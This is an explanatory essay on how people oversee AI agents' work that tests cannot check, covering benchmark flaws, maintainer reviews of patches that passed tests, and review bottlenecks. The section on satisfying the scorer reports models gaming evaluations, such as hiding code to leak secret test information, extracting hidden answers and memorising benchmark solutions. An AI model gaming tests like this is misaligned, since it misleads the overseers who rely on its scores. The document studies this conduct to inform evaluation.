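# Human oversight of AI agents' work that automatic tests cannot check

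## What kind of agent work can no test check?

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction between them. It can use tools to search the web, open and edit files, and write and execute code. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the delivered result, and a trace is the record of a run. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a trace can include the agent's reasoning in ordinary language, the tools it selected and the values it passed to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and any text or code it produced along the way.

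The same paper defines human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, interrupt or override an automated system. Much of this is easy when a program can mark the agent's result right or wrong. But people now also give agents work that no program can mark, such as a research finding, an evidence report or the redesign of a large codebase. An ordinary misunderstanding can make such work go wrong, even if the agent is not hostile or deceptive, and a person has to find the misunderstanding.

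### How long runs have become

By late 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* That is a developer's account of a showcase, and a typical run is probably much shorter. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" a day, where a workday means eight hours of continuous operation. The higher figure is about 46 hours, which is more than one agent can work in a day, and by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. The total therefore doesn't show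 how long a single run lasts, but it gives an idea of how much finished work each researcher receives.

The time horizon, the figure most often quoted here, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between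 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent well under an hour.

In the 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, mostly because too few of them were long. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and put the usual uncertainty at a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, for which the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter also quoted METR's David Rein,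 who called the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This figure is third-hand and deserves some caution.

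For judging how agents do on hard-to-check work, the choice of tasks is a bigger problem than the noise. METR built the suite behind the 16-hour warning from self-contained, well-specified tasks that a program can mark, and says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Horizons also vary widely by field. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

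Data from real work suggest the same. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete, without human intervention, 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On a crude reading, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours, whereas METR's newer tasks suggest they do so on tasks that take a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps prove the benchmarks mislead, because benchmarks that a machine can mark favour clearly defined tasks. The comparison is rougher than he allows, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, their choices shift as the models improve, and a task that needed one small correction presumably counts as a failure. Still,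 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### From a formal proof to a research direction

An automatic success criterion is any rule that a machine can apply to decide whether a task is done. It may be a test suite (a set of programs that check an output and return pass or fail), a proof checker or a known answer. Work is harder to check the less such rules capture what the person wanted.

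| Work | What a program can decide | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement is the theorem anyone meant |
| Code with tests | Whether the output is right for the inputs in the tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Code that others must maintain | The same, and whether the formatting follows the rules | Whether a newcomer could understand and extend it |
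| A data analysis | Whether the scripts run and the totals agree | Whether the data, comparisons and definitions fit the question |
| A policy report | Whether the quotations match their sources | Whether it weighs the evidence fairly and omits nothing important |
| A choice of research direction | Almost nothing at the time | Whether the direction deserves the months it will cost |

The same code can belong in two of these rows, because it can pass every test and still be unfit to go into the project. One of the tasks in METR's *Research Update* comes from stdlib, a large open-source JavaScript library that needed a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests. One of them gives the function a string of three emoji, requests the second, and passes only if the function returns exactly that emoji, so no reviewer has to read anything. But stdlib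 has hundreds of contributors, and its maintainers also want documentation that meets the project's standards and code that the next person can follow. METR's staff had to judge those by hand, since documentation is free-form prose and people can't easily write a test for its quality.

For the work that is hardest to check, even human judges have little to rely on but their experience. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

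The rows are not ordered by how hard the work is to do. Mathematicians may take decades to find a proof that a computer can verify in minutes, while an agent can write a readable but badly misleading policy report in a few hours.

Whether a test can check a kind of work can also affect how well agents do it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Scoring is straightforward when a program can do it, as in mathematics and coding, and much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Without a test, the developer has no clean signal to train on, and the person who receives the work has no automatic way to check it. METR raised the possibility that AI systems that grade other systems' output could fill part of this gap in training, and that agents may be improving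 on hard-to-test qualities about as fast as on the rest, but from a lower starting point.

### Why the check is missing

Often nobody wrote the whole goal down. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation by deleting 484 individual conditions from detailed specifications of software projects. They left the working code unchanged, so it contained rules that the specifications no longer mentioned. In one of their illustrations, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models. Whoever writes the program has to choose a rule, and that choice can reverse the models' ranking. An unstated goal is in theory the easiest of the causes to fix, because the person can state it. In practice, people discover many of their requirements only when they see a result that violates them.

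Sometimes the goal is clear but quality is still a matter of judgement. Competent readers will disagree about whether a given page meets the instruction "Write documentation that a new contributor can use", and a longer instruction will not give them a rule that settles the disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about long texts and code in general, where there is often no single correct answer to compare the output with.

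A third obstacle is time. A forecast has a right answer, and so, in a sense, does a choice of research direction, but the answer is known only months or years after someone has to decide whether to accept the work. A track record over many such decisions may help with later ones, but each result comes too late for the decision it concerns.

Other work could be checked today, but only by someone who knows enough. A formal proof or a jigsaw puzzle is far easier to check than to complete. The difference is smaller for a statistical analysis, because a reviewer who can tell that a method is wrong for the data could probably have chosen the method themselves. Mitchell and colleagues go further, saying that a person who approves an agent's steps has to assess each decision as an expert in the task. Many people delegate tasks because they lack that expertise.

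### Six hours with a survey

An invented case combines these difficulties. A government department has survey data on people who went through a job-training programme and people who did not. An official gives the files to an agent and asks whether the programme raised earnings. Six hours later the agent concludes, in a tidy report, that participants earn £200 a month more than the comparison group and that the programme works.

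The agent has dropped the incomplete records. Suppose the survey went to 1,000 participants and 1,000 non-participants. Suppose also that 700 participants answered the question on earnings, with an average of £2,100 a month, and 900 non-participants answered, with an average of £1,900, which gives the gain of £200. But if people tended to skip the question when they had little work, and those who skipped it in both groups earn £700 a month, including them would lower the participants' average to £1,680 and the non-participants' to £1,780. The participants would then earn £100 a month less than the non-participants.

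The agent has also chosen everyone in the survey who never applied for the programme as the comparison group. People often sign up for training just after losing a job, and some of them would have found another one anyway. Their recovery looks like an effect of the training when they are compared with people whose working lives were stable. The agent has also defined "earnings" as wages from an employer. If the programme taught plumbing and half the graduates now work for themselves, the data leave out much of what it achieved.

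Every script ran without error. The averages are correct for the records that remain, and a test suite could confirm that. Sun and colleagues use the term "consequential decisions" for choices like these, which an agent makes by itself and which change the result or what it means. One of their examples is dropping incomplete records, which can change the population that an analysis describes. They add that such a choice may be reasonable and still deserve the user's judgement. That is true here too, since many analysts drop incomplete records, and doing so would have done no harm with a different pattern of missing answers.

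### What there is to review

The official can review the result by reading the report and checking whether it makes sense. This may reveal a table that contradicts the text or an effect too large to believe, but it will not reveal the 400 missing people unless the report mentions them.

The official can instead review the agent's process by reading its trace. The trace includes the line of code that removed the records, but it also includes everything else from six hours of work, and Sun and colleagues note that the evidence for a single decision is typically scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. The agent's own explanation is not a safe shortcut because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the reasoning an agent states does not always reflect what drove its actions. The code's effect on the data is more reliable evidence. Mitchell and colleagues also hold that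 reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and they are plainly right in the survey case, where the report does not mention the exclusions.

Approving single actions is different from either. Many agents can stop before a step and ask for permission, for instance to run a command or delete a file. This is a sensible guard against harm that no one can undo, such as sending the survey data outside the department, because a review of the finished work would come too late. It offers much less protection against a wrong conclusion. The official would see separate requests to open a file, run a script and save a table, and would have no reason to refuse any of them. Whether the loss of 400 records matters depends on who those people were and what the agent concludes in the report, which it has not yet written when the official approves these steps.

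## Does passing the tests show that the work is good?

Where a test suite exists, a person can leave much of this reviewing to it. How much a passing result shows depends on where the tests came from. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to compare coding agents. Its makers took both the problems and the tests from real projects.

### How a test comes to stand in for a goal

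Each problem in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark starts when someone reports a fault in an open-source program. A developer writes a fix, adds tests for it and submits both as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or send back. The benchmark's makers later restore the code to its state before the fix and give an agent the text of the report, but not the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, which shows that it has not broken anything they cover. The agent solves the problem if every test passes.

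Each of these steps can leave out something that matters. The report may describe only part of what its writer wanted. The developer writes tests with one fix in mind and tries it on a few inputs, but the benchmark's makers use those tests to judge any other fix. The score also leaves out whatever else the maintainers care about, such as whether they will still understand the code in a year.

Instructions and tests can both leave out ordinary requirements, as they did in one task from METR's *Research Update*. The agent had to write a function for the stdlib library that applies a given operation to each element of an array. Its version returns the array, while the human developer's returns nothing, and the two treat empty places in the array differently. None of the six tests covers either difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was right. Other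 code that relies on one behaviour may break under the other without changing the test results.

Tests also catch faults that a reader would probably miss. Another task came from hypothesis, a Python library for testing software. The agent wrote a couple of lines that look correct and handle the example in the instructions. But they ignore any rules of their own that the library's users have registered for a type of data, so two of the tests failed.

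### What reviewers found in code that passed

METR studied how often agents' code passes the tests but is still not ready to use. It used 18 real tasks, 15 from the stdlib project and three from the hypothesis project, that had taken the projects' own developers 20 minutes to four hours (1.3 hours on average). The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and never saw the tests. It passed all of the human developer's tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one run by hand for each of 15 tasks. Four of these runs had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as delivered.

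The table gives the share of the reviewed runs in which METR's staff found each kind of fault.

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the agent's own code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar rule violations | 73% | 75% |
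| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every run had at least three of the five faults. Runs that passed the tests were much less likely to have a wrong core function, as expected, but the other faults were about as common among them. The right-hand column covers only four runs, so its 25% represents one run.

The repairs would not have taken very long. METR estimated 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the code that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developer needed for the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they came from its own staff rather than the projects' maintainers. Both projects are also large and have unusually strict standards. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about documentation, and some of the 15 results might have been good enough for that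 person.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with the people who make these decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 patches (code changes) by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged.

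The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore treated 68% as the full mark, so an agent would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even with this correction, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calculated a time horizon of about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means being accepted by the maintainers. The benchmark's tasks vary too little in length for either number to be precise, and METR is confident only that the gap between them is large.

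Maintainers rejected some patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others after finding that the patches broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, although every test had passed.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, but this is a weak reason to dismiss the result. Although reviewers disagree about details, the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. When METR used that lower bar for the agents as well, their scores under the maintainers were still only about half their scores under the tests. A better objection is that the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR accepts this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing the review.

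The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones do better on the qualities that the maintainers complained about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers of 36 open-source projects specified what they would require before merging a change. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on a revised version, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The revision makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, and the benchmark comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. The results still suggest that the gap METR found is shrinking but has not closed.

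Figures from everyday use look better for agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub merged 71% of agents' pull requests, ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, and they can ask for corrections before merging. They also merge work with faults. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. Developers merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags likely errors and poor style.

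*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 30 changes that agents claimed would make a program faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 of the changes met their criterion for an improvement, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the changes, but in 17 of these cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them could not have shown that the change worked.

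### When the test is wrong

Tests can fail correct work as well as pass flawed work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found flaws in the tests or description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable person.

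In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that didn't affect whether the fix worked. One set of tests, for the Python tool pylint, looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One fix for sympy, a mathematics library, repaired three faults. The problem description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so agents often repaired that one and failed.

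The 59.4% covers only problems that a model kept failing, which are more likely than the rest of the benchmark to have faulty tests. Even so, OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers, however, also looked at patches that failed the tests for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. That sample was small, and METR had not chosen it at random.

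A model can also pass the tests because it has memorized the solution. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of them, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these needed a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

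OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

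Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair tests, but at least 82 flawed problems got through. For the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI used AI agents to investigate suspicious tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately had five engineers look at each one. The review with agents found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents. Deciding whether a test is fair takes judgement, and even trained reviewers who spend a lot of time on it don't fully agree.

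### Satisfying the scorer

An agent can also pass the tests by exploiting the way a task is scored, even if it is not hostile. If using a loophole earns a high score during training, the training strengthens the habit of using loopholes.

It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human developer's finished fix on GitHub, although its instructions ruled out looking at later code. METR excluded those runs because it wanted to know whether the agent could write a fix itself. But someone who only wants the fault gone could sensibly copy an existing fix.

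In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The result depended entirely on whether passing the tests showed that the work was good. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

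METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR left the attempts out, it lost all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and got an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

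Each way of counting a cheating attempt has a problem. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out discards data where there is least of it. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement. According to METR, the result also depends on how well its staff and tools detect cheating, and the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

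The usual rule is surely right for a person who has given an agent real work, because the answer to a secret test is no use to them. But someone has to notice that the agent took a shortcut, and they can't tell that from the test result alone.

One remedy is to check how the agent worked as well as its answer. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) lists required steps for 20 research questions and uses an AI model to check whether agents followed them. One question concerned the points that older drivers had scored in a Formula One race. An agent running on GPT-4.1 gave the right total but added the points without the required calculation tool, and scored 84 out of 100 for its process. An agent running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for following the steps almost perfectly, but got the answer wrong. The study is small and the models are old, but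 the case shows that a list of steps, like a test, is a stand-in for the goal, so an agent can score well on it and still give a wrong answer.

### Would better tests close the gap?

Much of the trouble so far comes from bad or missing tests, and better tests can catch many faults. Programs already check formatting, and they can limit how many files an agent changes. They can also check the agent's own tests, the weakest point in METR's first study. One check in FrontierCode runs those tests on the original, faulty code and requires them to fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a similar check, which disables the code that the tests are meant to cover and sees whether they fail. A check like FrontierCode's would have exposed the 17 sets of tests in *Merged, Not Measured* that passed on the slow code. Anyone can check a claim about speed by measuring the speed again.

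Overly strict tests can also be partly fixed. Lu and colleagues use an AI model to adapt the tests to superficial choices in each solution, such as the name of a function. They also have each task's author write a deliberately lazy solution, to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one, to see whether it fails. By Cognition's own figures, wrong solutions pass these tests 81% less often than they pass those of SWE-bench Pro.

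All these methods require somebody to think of the fault before writing the check. In the example of the job-training survey, a short script that counted the records at every stage and raised an alarm if more than 5% disappeared would have caught the 400 missing people. But an official who thinks of writing that script has already realised that missing answers could distort the result, and could just as well have told the agent so at the start.

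An example from FrontierCode shows how specific such knowledge can be. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's behaviour cannot detect the difference. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The task's author had foreseen this and made sending every line through the function a condition for passing.

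That foresight takes a lot of time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, which may be reasonable for a benchmark that many models will take many times. That much time is much harder to justify for a report or an analysis that an agent will produce once, since the official could probably analyse the survey by hand in less.

Even careful planning cannot produce an automatic test for some qualities, such as clear documentation. The fairness of the survey's comparison group is another such quality, because it depends on why people apply for training, which the data may not record. FrontierCode has an AI model judge readability and similar qualities against written criteria, but these criteria, like tests, can be too narrow. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns that criteria tied to particular files may penalise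 a new feature that a developer could properly build in several ways.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended relying more on people. It pointed to the GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI described this approach as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

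## Why does human review become the bottleneck?

Having people grade each result is feasible if checking the work takes far less time than doing it, as it does for some tasks. Anyone can confirm within a few minutes that each row, column and box of a finished sudoku contains the digits 1 to 9, even if the puzzle took an hour to solve. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, finding the two primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

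### Where checking stops being easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he also gives examples where it disappears or reverses. Reading someone else's data-processing program to confirm that it works can take as long as writing one. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

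Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because a layperson can quickly see whether it works. That is true only if "works" refers to the pages the layperson opens. They can't see whether the site stores passwords safely or whether its engineers will still be able to change it next year.

Unlike a finished sudoku, the report on the job-training survey doesn't contain everything a reviewer needs to check it. Its £200 gain depends on how the agent handled missing answers, whom it used as the comparison group and what it counted as earnings. A reviewer has to find each of these choices, consider the alternatives and recalculate the result for those that matter, which means redoing much of the original analysis. Each additional choice also multiplies the possible versions of the analysis. Three choices with two options each allow eight versions, and ten allow 1,024.

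Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make checking easier. But preparation also takes time, and it is easiest to justify when people can reuse the checks many times, as with the FrontierCode tasks.

### Does training favour work that a machine can mark?

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Speed is a large part of the reason, because a program can score many attempts for the model to learn from in less time than an expert needs to read one report.

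As evidence, Wei says that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark that was hard to check would have difficulty becoming popular. Popular benchmarks would therefore be easy to check even if models were improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to check.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports mixed results. In one test, Claude has to make a program run faster while still passing its correctness checks, so a machine can score every attempt. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. To test judgement, Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments,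 when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Those two tests use scales too different to show how much faster the first skill improved. And Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which is a large gain on work that should be hard to train for. However, a Claude model graded both these tasks and the test of judgement.

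Wei's law is convincing about which tasks are easiest to train on, but it is a poor basis for predicting that agents will stay bad at the rest. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tasks that come with their own check, such as code with tests, from tasks such as competition mathematics, where the developer can check the training problems only because someone already has the answers. Training on solved problems may still make an agent better at new ones for which the user has no answers. The agent's work then improves, but checking it takes the user as long as before.

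### When only production gets faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes what follows. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight to produce the work and two to review it. If an agent produces the work ten times as fast, the eight hours become 48 minutes and the job takes 2.8 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast overall. If the agent produces the work instantly, the two hours of review remain, and the gain is fivefold. The general formula is:

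speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that work gets. As k grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 5 when p is 0.8.

This assumes that an agent's work takes no longer to review than a colleague's. If the reviewer needs four hours because they have to reconstruct the agent's choices, the greatest possible gain falls to 2.5. Using more agents does not help, because a person who spends two hours on each review can finish only four in an eight-hour day. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

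Anthropic says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as its staff produce more code, and gives this as an example of Amdahl's law. By then, its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It doesn't say how long the code waits for review. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports that directors at other companies began to describe the same problem in January. Both accounts rely on what managers have noticed rather than on measurements of the bottleneck.

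### When is delegating worth the review?

Amdahl's law is about time, and leaves out the faults that a reviewer misses. A simple model can include them. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Doing a task oneself costs T hours, and delegating it costs:

s + r + q·d·T + q·(1 − d)·L

Specifying the task takes s hours and reviewing the result takes r. The chance that the result is bad is q, and the reviewer catches a share d of the bad results. L is the loss, in hours, when the reviewer misses one. The third term is the expected time spent redoing work that fails review, and the fourth is the expected loss from bad work that gets through.

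Let T = 8, s = 0.5, r = 1.5, q = 0.3 and d = 0.7. If L is 20, delegating takes 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.68 + 1.8 = 5.48 hours and saves the person about two and a half. If L is 100, the last term rises to 9 and the total to 12.68 hours, so the person would do better to do the task themselves. They could also delegate it and skip the review, which makes both r and d zero.

| Loss from a missed fault (L) | Do it oneself | Delegate and review | Delegate without review |
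|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 | 4.58 | 3.5 |
| 20 hours | 8 | 5.48 | 6.5 |
| 100 hours | 8 | 12.68 | 30.5 |

With these numbers, skipping the review takes the least time when L is below about 15 hours. Delegating with a review takes the least time when L is between that and 48 hours, and above 48 hours the person should do the work. This fits *Agentic Code Review* (2026), which says that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application have different problems to solve.

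If the agent improves and q falls from 0.3 to 0.1, with L still at 20, delegating with a review takes 3.16 hours. The review still takes 1.5 of those hours, so its share of the total rises from 27% to 47%. Even with a perfect agent, someone who kept reviewing would spend two hours specifying and reviewing. But with q at 0.1, delegating without a review takes only 2.5 hours, so the person has a reason to stop reviewing.

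The model assumes that the person redoes rejected work by hand, that the reviewer never rejects good work, and that the person's own work is faultless. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic for code, since METR estimated that repairing code that had passed the tests would take about a third of the original time. If the reviewer rejected a tenth of the good results, delegating would take 0.56 hours longer. The assumption of faultless human work can change which option takes less time. If one in 20 of the person's own results contained a fault that wasted 100 hours, doing the task oneself would take 13 hours on average, including time lost to faults, slightly more than the 12.68 for delegating.

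The person who skips a review may also not be the one harmed by a missed fault. Suppose a missed fault takes up 100 hours of people's time, but only 10 of them fall on the company that used the agent. An unreviewed job then takes up 3.5 hours of the company's time on average, less than either alternative, and 27 hours of everyone else's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on this problem. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while human time limits how far the cost of checking it can fall. More and more work then becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check, and firms find it profitable to use that work unchecked because others bear part of the risk.

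The theory could also explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of AI, since people can check them in seconds. But Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and how soon it applies depends on how expensive checking remains.

### What one company did with its reviews

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement.

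Some of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. To separate these out, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

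The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
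| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these rounded figures, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Waiting times show that the company kept up by sending less work through careful review, which had not become any faster. The time from the first piece of code to the merge rose until, in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and that figure fell again in 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

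Review became thinner because there was much more to review, about 90% of it AI-written by the end. Reviewers do not seem to have been more careless with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first review to merge, and were no less likely to get a human review.

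This is one company, and an unusual one, with no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools. Others may respond differently. *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck*, a post on Honeycomb's company blog, describes a software team's decision to keep human review even though it slowed things down. The team says that its overall pace held up and that its members shared more knowledge. This is the team's own account, but it shows that cutting back on review is a choice.

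### Do flat revert rates show that review held up?

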